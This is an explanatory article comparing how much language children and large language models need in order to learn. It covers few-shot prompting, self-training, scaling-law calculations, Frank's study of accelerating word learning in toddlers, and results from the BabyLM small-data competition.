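# How fast people and language models learn: examples needed, few-shot prompting and the limits of self-improvement

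## Three ways of learning and how their speed is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network (a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic) that predicts how a text continues. People and language models both learn language largely through exposure to a lot of it, but a person is fluent after tens of millions of words, while developers train leading models on trillions. Yet a trained model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples in its prompt, the text that a user types in. Developers also increasingly train models on text that models wrote. Whether a model counts as a fast or slow learner depends on which of these processes one measures, and from what starting point.

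### Tokens, weights and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines as units of input to the model, usually smaller than a word. Common words tend to get one token each, and rare ones are split into several. In an example from *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course in language processing, the long but ordinary "undoubtedly" is one token and "beeaaaach" is several. Words can be split down to single characters or bytes if necessary, so a model can take in a word that nobody has written before. Token counts are somewhat higher than word counts because they include punctuation and parts of words (Frank, 2023, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*).

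Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again.

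During training the true continuation is already there in the text, so the program can grade each prediction at once. The grade is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

If the sentence continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn the input into probabilities. For each weight, the training program works out which small change would lower the average loss over a batch of text, then makes those changes. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights. After training, the weights stay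 fixed while the model answers.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set, such as legal or medical documents. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, to predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data.

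### One new word, learned three ways

Brown and colleagues invented the verb "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something. A model that has not been trained on the word can learn it in three ways.

Suppose the word catches on and a few hundred sentences with "screeg" in them appear online. A developer fine-tunes the model on them. At first the model gives a low probability to "sword" or "shield" near the unfamiliar tokens, so the loss is high and the training program adjusts the weights. With enough sentences, the model will use the word sensibly for every user from then on, even when nothing in the prompt explains it. Models learn nearly all their ordinary vocabulary this way during pretraining, from text that people wrote.

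A model can learn more quickly from its prompt. Brown and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-3 a series of invented words with definitions and asking for a sentence using each one. They wrote the first sentence themselves as an example. For "screeg", the model produced a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is slightly awkward but plausible for a toy sword fight. The text in the prompt changes the numbers that the network computes on the way to its next prediction, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt contains a few worked examples (one-shot with a single example, zero-shot with an instruction alone). The model loses what it learned about a word once the definition is removed from the prompt.

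The last way is to train the model on its own writing. The developer leaves the definition in the prompt, collects a thousand sentences from the model, then removes the definition and fine-tunes the model on those sentences. The model can now use the word without the definition in its prompt, and a person had to write only one line about it. Everything the sentences convey about screeging came from that line or from the old weights, and the fine-tuning also teaches the model the stray "h" in "screeghed".

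This is self-training, which means training a model, or its successor, on text that the model produced. A similar method is to train on another model's text. Frank mentions TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that a large model wrote, on which small models trained with surprising success. (In an older use, Jurafsky and Martin apply "self-training" to ordinary pretraining, because the text supplies its own correct answers, but people wrote that text.) If no data, check or score comes from outside the model, the process is a closed loop. The screeg example isn't closed, because a person supplied the definition. The fear with closed loops is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy as successive models train on their predecessors' outputs. A verifier, meaning anything that judges whether an answer is right, could remove the bad sentences before training. If the verifier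 draws on something the model lacks, the loop is no longer closed.

### Three measures of speed

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Writers use the term for at least three different quantities and switch between them without saying so.

*Total data* is everything a learner takes in while going from nothing to the stated level. *Extra data* is what an experienced learner needs to add one more skill. *Gain from the next example* is how much one more example improves performance, which is the slope of the learning curve at that point. For example, two invented learners, A and B, first learn a language and then encounter an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

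| | Learner A | Learner B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total data: words needed, from nothing, to score 80% on a language test | 50 million | 5 billion | A |
| Score on the puzzle before any example | 20% | 60% | |
| Extra data: examples needed to score 80% on the puzzle | 6 | 4 | B |
| Gain from the next example | 10 points | 5 points | A |

A learns the language from a hundredth as many words as B. But B reaches 80% on the puzzle with fewer examples because it starts at 60%, even though each example raises its score only half as much as A's. The ranking on extra data also depends on the target score, since both need eight examples to reach 100%. The top row is independent of the others. If A had needed 500 billion words to learn the language, B would lead on total data, but the puzzle scores would be the same.

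Real models show the same split between total training data and the examples needed to learn something new. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 takes a step towards human efficiency at test time, when it needs only a few examples in the prompt, but that it is pretrained on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, say current models need too much total data and too many examples per word, but their experiment separates the two measures. They trained a small network on 5.8 million tokens of speech addressed to children, using a routine designed to teach it to learn new words from context. It then scored 72% at matching a sentence to one of four unfamiliar words, against 71% for Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with orders of magnitude more pretraining. However, the small network had practised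 exactly this exercise, and Llama-3 can do many other things. Because the two models had not reached the same general level, the experiment allows a like-for-like comparison only on new words, not on total data.

The gain from an example is harder to measure than the table suggests, because real learning curves are not straight lines. *From Data to Knowledge*, a 2025 paper on how efficiently language models learn facts, counts how often each fact occurs in the training text. It finds that large and small models differ little on common facts, but larger models do better on rare ones. A test made up of common facts would miss most of that difference.

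The examples a person learns from are also hard to count. Jurafsky and Martin put a young American adult's vocabulary at 30,000 to 100,000 words, depending on what counts as knowing a word, and infer that children must learn about 7 to 10 words a day. At certain ages, children's vocabulary grows faster than they encounter new words. Reading one word apparently strengthens their grasp of related ones, so sentences that don't contain a word can also help teach it.

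### Where the learner starts

B's head start in the table is a prior, meaning what a learner already expects before it sees the examples. Every learner has one. An untrained network has random weights, and its only expectations come from its design. A pretrained model has whatever it learned from trillions of tokens. A newborn has heard little language but has a brain shaped by evolution, and Frank reports that some psychologists believe infants have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events. An adult also has decades of experience talking, reading and handling things.

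Much confusion comes from comparing learners that start from different points. An adult can learn a card game in ten minutes while an untrained network needs millions of rounds, but the adult has played other games. The adult's ten minutes should be compared with the few examples given to a pretrained model, because both are extra data. For total data, the comparison is between a child's first years and pretraining, though it is rough because a newborn does not start from random weights.

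*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much pretraining on English text reduces the data a network needs to learn to predict Python code. One pretrained network with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A network of the same size trained from scratch needed about 300 million characters, roughly a thousand times as much, to reach the same loss. Since size and loss were equal, the difference came from the prior that the first network acquired in pretraining. But the pretraining text contained 24 billion characters, about eighty times the Python that the untrained network needed. The pretrained network therefore counts as the more efficient learner only if its pretraining data is excluded.

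They fitted a scaling law to the saving:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the amount of Python data that pretraining saves, D_F is the amount used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants. For English text to Python, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raises the saving by only about half, while a network ten times larger saves about 2.4 times as much. Pretraining helps most when examples of the new skill are scarce, and the formula holds only in that case. With plenty of Python, small networks did better when trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made them harder to change. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and they leave open whether it affects large models or whether better tuning would prevent it.

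An image model's performance after fine-tuning also depends heavily on the pretrained model. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect, followed by the size of the model, and that the amount of fine-tuning data had comparatively little.

If a prior can replace examples, a score alone cannot show how well a system learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) illustrates this with a lookup table that answers each new case with the stored response to the most similar old one. With unlimited training data, the table could master any video game while barely generalising. A programmer could get the same result with no data by writing the solution into the software. A fair comparison must therefore control for both experience and built-in knowledge, including any knowledge of the task that developers put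 into the system.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages, a new one each time, and on no human language. They then fixed the weights and fed it Wikipedia in six languages. Its loss started at eight bits per byte, the loss from guessing blindly among the 256 possible bytes, and after a million bytes had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The network is remarkably efficient if only its exposure to real language is counted. However, predicting bytes well is far from being able to hold a conversation. The developers also chose the training settings by how well the result carried over to natural language, so some knowledge of real languages entered through those settings.

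### Computation and energy

The same network also shows why data and computation need to be measured separately. It processed 150 billion artificial tokens before training on any real language, so a count of its language data would leave out all of that computation. Computation depends on the size of the network, the amount of text and the number of passes over it. A developer who trains a network on the same book four times uses four times the computation of a single pass but still supplies only one book of data. Self-training goes further in using computation in place of new data, since the developer uses it both to generate the text and to train on it.

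Learning from a short prompt still depends on the computation already used in pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python training data was scarce, fine-tuned models used less computation than models trained from scratch, not counting pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Brown and colleagues estimated that the trained model could write a hundred pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

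## How much language children and models take in

Researchers estimate how much language a child hears over several years by recording hours or days of the child's life, counting the words and extrapolating. Some count from transcripts typed by hand. Others put a small recorder in the child's clothing, leave it running all day and use software to estimate the number of adult words. The best-known recorder of this type is LENA. A few researchers fix a camera to the child's head, which also records what the child sees while people talk.

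### Words heard by ages 3, 13 and 18

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used hand-made transcripts of 42 children, in which the typical child heard 1,537 words an hour from adults. At twelve waking hours a day, that comes to 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by the third birthday. One standard deviation above or below the middle changes the total by a factor of 1.7, which gives a range of 12 to 35 million words by age three.

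The multiplication works only if adults talk to a baby about as much as to a toddler. Frank checked this in four other collections of recordings, made with LENA devices or head cameras, and found no appreciable change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months. A constant rate after 36 months is an assumption.

In his 2023 article Frank had set wider limits, from 100,000 words a month for children who hear little speech to a million for those who hear a great deal. Carried forward to later ages, the three rates give these totals:

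| Age | 100,000 a month | 561,000 a month | 1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 million | 20 million | 36 million |
| 13 | 16 million | 88 million | 156 million |
| 18 | 22 million | 121 million | 216 million |

The middle figure for age 13 is close to 100 million words, the upper limit in BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized collections of text.

The table leaves out reading. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, and Frank put the total for a literate 20-year-old at up to 400 million, or more for someone who reads constantly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour.

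Children may need fewer words than these totals, which count what they happen to hear. Frank points out that a child at the bottom of the range still learns to talk and can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. He told *MIT Technology Review* for its August 2026 article "Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why" that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying of OpenAI's 2019 model, "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator."

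### How much text developers use

The companies behind the leading closed models keep the size of their training data secret. Patel guesses that it is between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. Some developers publish their figures. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, and Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. The table below converts each model's tokens to words at three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, and divides the result by the number of words a typical child has heard.

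| Model | Tokens | Words per word heard by age 3 | Words per word heard by age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2026 (Patel's guess) | 10 trillion to 100 trillion or more | 370,000 to 3.7 million or more | 62,000 to 620,000 or more |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 36 trillion | 1.3 million | 220,000 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 15 trillion | 560,000 | 93,000 |
| Unnamed commercial model, leaked in 2023 | 3.6 trillion | 130,000 | 22,000 |
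| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 52,000 | 8,700 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion | 11,000 | 1,900 |

Chinchilla was an experimental model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Frank's figure for GPT-3, 500 billion tokens, is the size of the dataset OpenAI assembled. Brown and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion tokens drawn from it.

Frank's 2023 article put the gap in language intake between people and models at three to five orders of magnitude. The gap has since grown, because developers train models on more text every year and children hear no more than they did. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, but that is true only at the top of his own range, which is 200 trillion tokens for models compared with 200 million for people.

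The ratio of training text to the language a child hears rose fifty-fold in the four years from GPT-3 to Llama 3. Meta kept training because the loss kept falling and text was cheap compared with running a larger model for every user, so the rise doesn't show that Llama 3 learns fifty times more slowly. The ratio compares what a child hears with what a developer chose to use, and neither figure shows the minimum the learner needed. Children and models also end up with different skills. A three-year-old can hold a conversation about the room they are sitting in but can't write computer code or answer questions about tax law, as Llama 3 can. Frank suspects that some of the apparent gap comes from testing, since researchers give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of support.

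### Words, tokens and bytes

The ratio of a model's language input to a child's depends partly on whether each is counted in words or tokens, though the choice doesn't change the order of magnitude. Articles often divide a model's tokens by a child's words, which gives about 740,000 for Llama 3 and a three-year-old. Converting the model's tokens into words first gives 560,000. Transcripts of talk with children contain more tokens per word than ordinary prose. The 24 million words that Frank used to train his own models came to about 47 million tokens. At that rate, the child has heard 40 million tokens and the ratio is 380,000.

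Counting what children see makes a much larger difference. Patel estimates that all the sensory information a person takes in by adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The ratio of Llama 3's training data to an 18-year-old's input then falls from 93,000 to 1,500 if the person's total is 10 billion tokens, and to 150 if it is 100 billion.

Measured in raw bytes, though, a young child takes in more than a language model. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, a child who is awake twelve hours a day receives about 95 trillion bytes through the eyes by age three. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 60 trillion. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued from a similar count that text is a poor source of data for machines to learn from. Sound adds little to the child's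 total, because intelligible speech can be recorded at a few thousand bytes a second, about a thousandth of the rate for sight.

The byte count is the least reliable of the three. It is proportional to the rate per fibre, which is a guess. Most of what reaches the eye also repeats what reached it a moment earlier, so a good compression program would shrink the visual data from a morning in the kitchen far more than the text of a novel. Much of the gap between Patel's billions and LeCun's trillions comes from how much of that repetition each of them counts. Whether sight helps a child learn words is a separate question. For language alone, a typical 18-year-old has heard between a thousandth and a millionth of what developers train a large model on, depending on the model.

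### What more text does to a model's loss

A developer who wants to use less text can make up for some of it with a larger model. Scaling laws put a number on the exchange. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

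L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the measurements.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A writer can continue "So long and thanks for" in several ways, and no amount of training would let a model determine which one the writer picked. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having seen too little text. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively.

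Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.083 and its data term 0.163, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. Training it on ten times as much text, or 12.6 trillion more tokens, would reduce the data term to 0.086 and lower the predicted loss by less than 0.08.

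Each doubling of the text cuts the data term by about 18%, because 2^−0.28 is about 0.82. Each doubling also takes twice as many new tokens as the one before, and the term it cuts is already smaller. In the terms used for learners A and B, the gain from the next example falls steeply as the number of examples grows.

### Would an unlimited model need less text?

Larger models learn more from the same text, but Patel says that under the scaling law, even infinitely many parameters would cut the text needed for a given loss only about tenfold. He gives no derivation, but the result can be derived from the formula in a few lines. He is responding to some people's expectation that the gap in data between models and humans will close as models grow, since the human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections and he puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters.

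Take a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer divided a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text so as to get the lowest loss. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. The developer could therefore add 1% to the parameters and remove 1% of the text at no extra cost. The parameter term would fall by about a per cent of its size and the data term would rise by about b per cent of its size. At the best division these two changes cancel, otherwise the developer could still improve on it:

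a × (A/N^a) = b × (B/D^b)

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, or 0.82 times with the 2022 constants. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and the developer can discard text until the data term has risen to 1.82 times its old value, at which point the loss is back where it started. Because the data term depends on D only through D^b, the text can shrink by a factor of

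(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Patel's "about tenfold" is a fair rounding. Model size cancels out of the calculation, so the answer is the same for every compute-optimal model.

The constants are open to doubt. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the original measurements from a chart in the 2022 article and found that the constants fitted them badly. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values the saving is 7.1-fold, slightly less than before.

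Many models, however, are far from compute-optimal. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on the full 15 trillion tokens because a small model takes less compute to run. With the 2022 constants, its parameter term is 0.175 and its data term is 0.084. If the parameter term were zero, the data term could triple without raising the loss, and about one fifty-fifth of the text would be enough. The table compares this model with a compute-optimal one and with a model of the size that Patel guesses for today's leading models, assumed to be trained on 100 trillion tokens.

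| Saving in text with unlimited parameters | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55-fold | 166-fold |
| 5 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 3.3-fold | 8.3-fold |

Most of the 55-fold saving does not require an infinitely large model, because the small Llama was trained on so much text largely to make up for its size. According to the 2022 fit, a compute-optimal model with 26 billion parameters would match the small Llama's loss after 2.3 trillion tokens, which is 6.5 times less text. An infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less than that.

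Patel's figure holds for large models but not for small ones trained on a great deal of text. His conclusion holds for both. Even with a 55-fold saving, the small Llama would need 270 billion tokens, or about 200 billion words, which is around 1,700 times what a typical 18-year-old has heard. With the 2024 constants, it would still need about 560 times what the 18-year-old has heard. The formula can also predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. With the 2022 constants, it predicts a loss of 3.8 for a model of unlimited size trained on 160 million tokens, roughly what that 18-year-old has heard, and 2.0 for a model with GPT-3's parameter count and training text.

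All of this applies the formula far outside the range of the measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, which is far from both an infinite model and the amount of text a child takes in. The calculation also assumes that the two terms stay separate at any size, so that extra parameters never change how much a model learns from each token. If a huge model did learn more from each token, the data term would shrink along with the parameter term and the saving would be larger. Small errors in b also change the result a lot because the last step raises a number to the power 1/b, which is why two fits to nearly the same measurements give 55 and 166.

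The formula also describes only one way of training, because it was fitted to models of one general design that were trained on their text in a single pass. A developer with only 160 million tokens would train on them many times, and the formula does not cover the benefit of that repetition. Equal loss also need not mean equal skill, since a model can get slightly better at predicting web pages without getting any better at following a conversation. The calculation supports the conclusion that making present models larger, with the same design and training, would leave most of the gap in place. This is narrower than Patel's inference that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

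### Do children learn faster as they go?

Scaling laws describe a learner whose proportional returns stay constant. In his 2026 study Frank tested whether children learn words on the same terms.

He pictures each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. If drops are the same size at every age, hearing a word once teaches a two-year-old as much as a one-year-old, but if they get bigger with age, it teaches the older child more.

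The data came from parents, who marked the words their child says on a standard checklist, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory. Frank used the records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months whose parents had completed the checklist at least three times. Each child was growing up with one language, which was American English in three of the five collections and Norwegian and Japanese in the other two.

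His model gives each word j a difficulty δ_j and each child i an ability θ_i that grows with age. The probability that the child says the word is

P = exp(θ_i − δ_j) / (1 + exp(θ_i − δ_j))

and the ability at age t, in months, is

θ_i(t) = ξ_i + κ_i · log(t/18) + log H

Here ξ_i is the child's efficiency at 18 months, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and κ_i is the exponent that measures acceleration. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ = 1, which Frank calls a pure accumulator, doubling the child's age doubles the odds. If κ is above 1, the odds grow faster than the child's total experience.

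Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. The chance at 24 months would be 13% with κ = 1 and 75% with κ = 11.5, the value Frank found in the largest English collection.

Across the five collections, the average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Frank estimates that 99.5% of children have an exponent above 1. The exponents stayed high when he refitted the model with parts of the word list removed, with laxer and stricter rules for discarding odd records, and with children whose parents had completed the list only twice. He also used earlier checklists from 371 Norwegian children to predict a later one. Given five earlier checklists, the model with acceleration predicted better than the pure accumulator for 92% of the children. The exponents of individual children are much less certain. When Frank had only two earlier checklists, giving each child a separate exponent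 made the predictions worse than using one for everybody.

For the comparison, he trained small GPT-2 networks, with 124 million parameters and random starting weights, on transcripts of English conversations with children. The full set contains 24 million words, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked the loss on 609 words from the checklist during training and fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's loss. The slopes of these curves, which are in the same units as κ, clustered around 1.

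In that first test, the networks read the same transcripts up to twenty times, which is unlike how children hear language. Frank therefore trained another 180 networks on 18 nested collections, from half a million words up to the full 24 million, with each larger collection representing an older child. The slopes again showed no sign of acceleration. Average loss on the checklist words followed a scaling law with a data exponent of 0.32, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for models trained on thousands of times more data. Each doubling of the transcripts removed about 20% of the loss that more data could remove, whether the network started from one million words or twelve million.

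### Fewer exposures per word

If children learn more from each time they hear a word as they get older, they should need to hear new words fewer times. Frank worked out the age at which half of children say each English word, then used transcripts to estimate how often a child has heard the word by then. The estimates are much lower for words learned at later ages. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

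The pattern is much clearer for nouns than for other words. Age accounts for 38% of the variation in exposures among nouns, but only 13% among function words such as "the" and "of", 7% among action words and 3% among descriptive words. The pure accumulator does worse, predicting that children learn the words on the list at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years, although nearly all the children in the data were saying many of these words before age three.

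Older toddlers also recognise familiar words faster, which leaves them more time to make sense of the rest of a sentence. Frank, Zettersten and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined data from many experiments and found that word recognition improves steadily from infancy to age five and is closely linked to early vocabulary. Faster recognition could therefore be one source of the acceleration, along with better memory and the use of known words to work out new ones.

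The exponents deserve some caution, because a steep curve can arise even when each example adds the same amount of learning. If a bucket needs fifty equal drops to fill, and they fall at random but at a steady average rate, it will almost certainly not be full for a long time, and soon afterwards it almost certainly will be. Around the midpoint, the log-odds that it is full rise with a slope of about 11 on Frank's scale. A parent's checklist records only whether a child has learned a word, which is like recording only whether the bucket is full, whereas a network's loss on a word falls a little with each example. Some of the difference between 11 for children and 1 for networks may therefore come from comparing a yes-or-no measure with a gradual one. Frank did fit the networks' type of curve to the children's data and still found high values, but those data were yes-or-no answers.

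The falling number of exposures is better evidence that children speed up, since the number would be the same at every age if each exposure taught the same amount and each word took the same amount of learning. Its weakness is that the checklist contains words many children say by the age of two or three. It would seldom include a rare word that takes hundreds of exposures to learn, so the rare words on it are the ones children find easy.

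Frank names further limits. Parents report what a child says, which depends on control of the tongue and lips as well as on knowing the word, so part of the acceleration may come from better speech control rather than faster learning. He fitted curves to existing records and did not experimentally change children's experience. The exposure counts are based on an average child's input, which includes words that were overheard or came with nothing in view to indicate their meaning. The records stop at 36 months, so they don't show whether the returns keep rising through the years in which a child hears most of the 121 million words.

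## Language models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can test how much text a model needs by training it on roughly as many words as a child hears, then checking what it has learned. If the model learns less than a child does, the cause must be something other than the number of words, such as the design of the learner, the kind of language it gets, or what a child sees and does while people talk.

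The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts that a model trained on a dataset this small will perform poorly. In much of the work on small datasets, researchers look for model designs and training methods that perform better than the law predicts.

### BabyLM's corpus and tests

In BabyLM, a yearly competition since 2023, entrants train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The larger contest allows 100 million words and the smaller one 10 million, which a child has heard by 18 months at Frank's middle rate.

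The BabyLM corpus resembles a child's input more in size than in content. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that film subtitles made up 31% of the first edition's text and two versions of Wikipedia another 25%. Only 4.2 million of the 98 million words came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. By 2025 the organisers had increased the CHILDES portion to 29 million words.

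The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Guessing would score 50%.

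This method needs no instructions, which models this small can't use. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, tried replacing some fine-tuning tests with prompts and concluded that training on so little text doesn't produce robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The organisers therefore fine-tune each model on labelled examples for GLUE, a set of tests of meaning that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another.

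### The winning designs

The table compares the BLiMP scores of the winners of the first two editions with those of an ordinary small model and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, an ordinary small model | 63% | 75% | |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% | |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81% | 86% | |
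| Llama 2 | | | 84% |

People judging alone score about 89%. ELC-BERT is a masked model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. Each of its layers receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas a layer in an ordinary network receives a running total. On GLUE, ELC-BERT scored 78% after training on 100 million words and Llama 2 scored 84%, although Llama 2 worked from examples in its prompt while the small models were fine-tuned.

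ELC-BERT achieved these results by training on the same text many times. It made more than 450 passes over the 100 million words and more than 2,000 over the 10 million, for totals of about 45 billion and 20 billion words. Its word count is therefore comparable to a child's only if repeated passes are not counted.

GPT-BERT learns from the same text in two ways, by filling in hidden tokens and by predicting the next token. Its developers also changed the corpus, taking a third of the text from BabyLM, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a large language model. BabyLM's word limit covers the words taken from Cosmopedia but not the far larger amount of text used to train the model that wrote them.

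For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the training data, partly because a child is unlikely to hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times. They also gave separate prizes for language tasks and for "human likeness". The human-likeness score depends partly on whether the words that are hard for a model are also the ones people read slowly, and whether the model forms the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed" as people do.

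The 2025 winner on language tasks among models trained on 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with varying amounts of text removed. It averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT that the organisers had trained under the new limit. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner was AMLM, whose training hides tokens that the model predicts poorly more often than those it predicts well. It scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT. The prizes for human likeness went to a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and to one that divides its work among several smaller networks.

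In a new contest that year, entrants could use a larger model as a teacher. The winning student model, BLM, wrote continuations of stories, a Llama model scored them, and reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust BLM's weights. BLM's language average was 54.4, barely above the 54.1 of the organisers' own entry. Charpentier and colleagues judge that such teaching is not yet as effective as plain pretraining on human-written text.

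*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which adds Dutch and Chinese. When *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared in September, the best grammar scores were 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese, the last two after training on 50 million words each. Small models therefore do well on grammar in Dutch and Chinese too, though the tests differ between languages. The English score is lower than GPT-BERT's in 2024, when models could make unlimited passes over the training text, so some of the earlier success probably came from extra computation.

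### Ordering the text and adding pictures

Children hear short, simple sentences before long ones, and 13 of the 31 teams that entered in 2023 tried giving their models text in a similar order. They sorted it by sentence length, by how common the words were, by grammatical complexity or by how badly another model predicted the text. Most found no consistent improvement over shuffled text. One team tested a range of these orderings with careful controls and found none that helped in every case.

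Later editions had the same result. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compared ordered with mixed training on three blends of English, Dutch and Chinese in which English was the largest part. Ordered training scored 0.1 to 0.7 points lower on every blend, averaged across the three languages. Schemes that adapt to the model have done better, such as AMLM, which changes what it hides during training according to the model's errors.

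Adding images to the training data has helped no more than ordering the data. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on text and images beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 only one team entered a model of this kind, and it averaged 19.9 across tests of language and human-likeness, against 31.1 for the better baseline.

This is weak evidence about whether sight helps a child to learn language. Half the words in the picture corpus came from photo captions. A caption describes a scene to someone who may know nothing about it, but a parent talks to a child about what is happening in front of them both. The organisers also supplied the images as lists of numbers already computed by another network, which Charpentier and colleagues think may have hindered the entrants.

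### Harder grammar and knowledge of the world

Another 2023 entry scored 86% on BLiMP and GPT-BERT only matched that a year later, although Warstadt and colleagues had thought after the first edition that models would probably reach human level within a few years. The human target may also be too low. The 89% figure comes from 20 paid volunteers, who each judged 335 pairs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that combining the volunteers' answers gives 96%, which may be the fairer standard because individual slips cancel out.

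BLiMP also covers mostly common constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, even though "is" comes first. Children seldom hear sentences that show whether to move the main clause's auxiliary or the first one, yet they learn the right rule. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such rarer constructions. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children have heard roughly 50 million words by age five, and several studies find that they process grammar much as adults do by that age.

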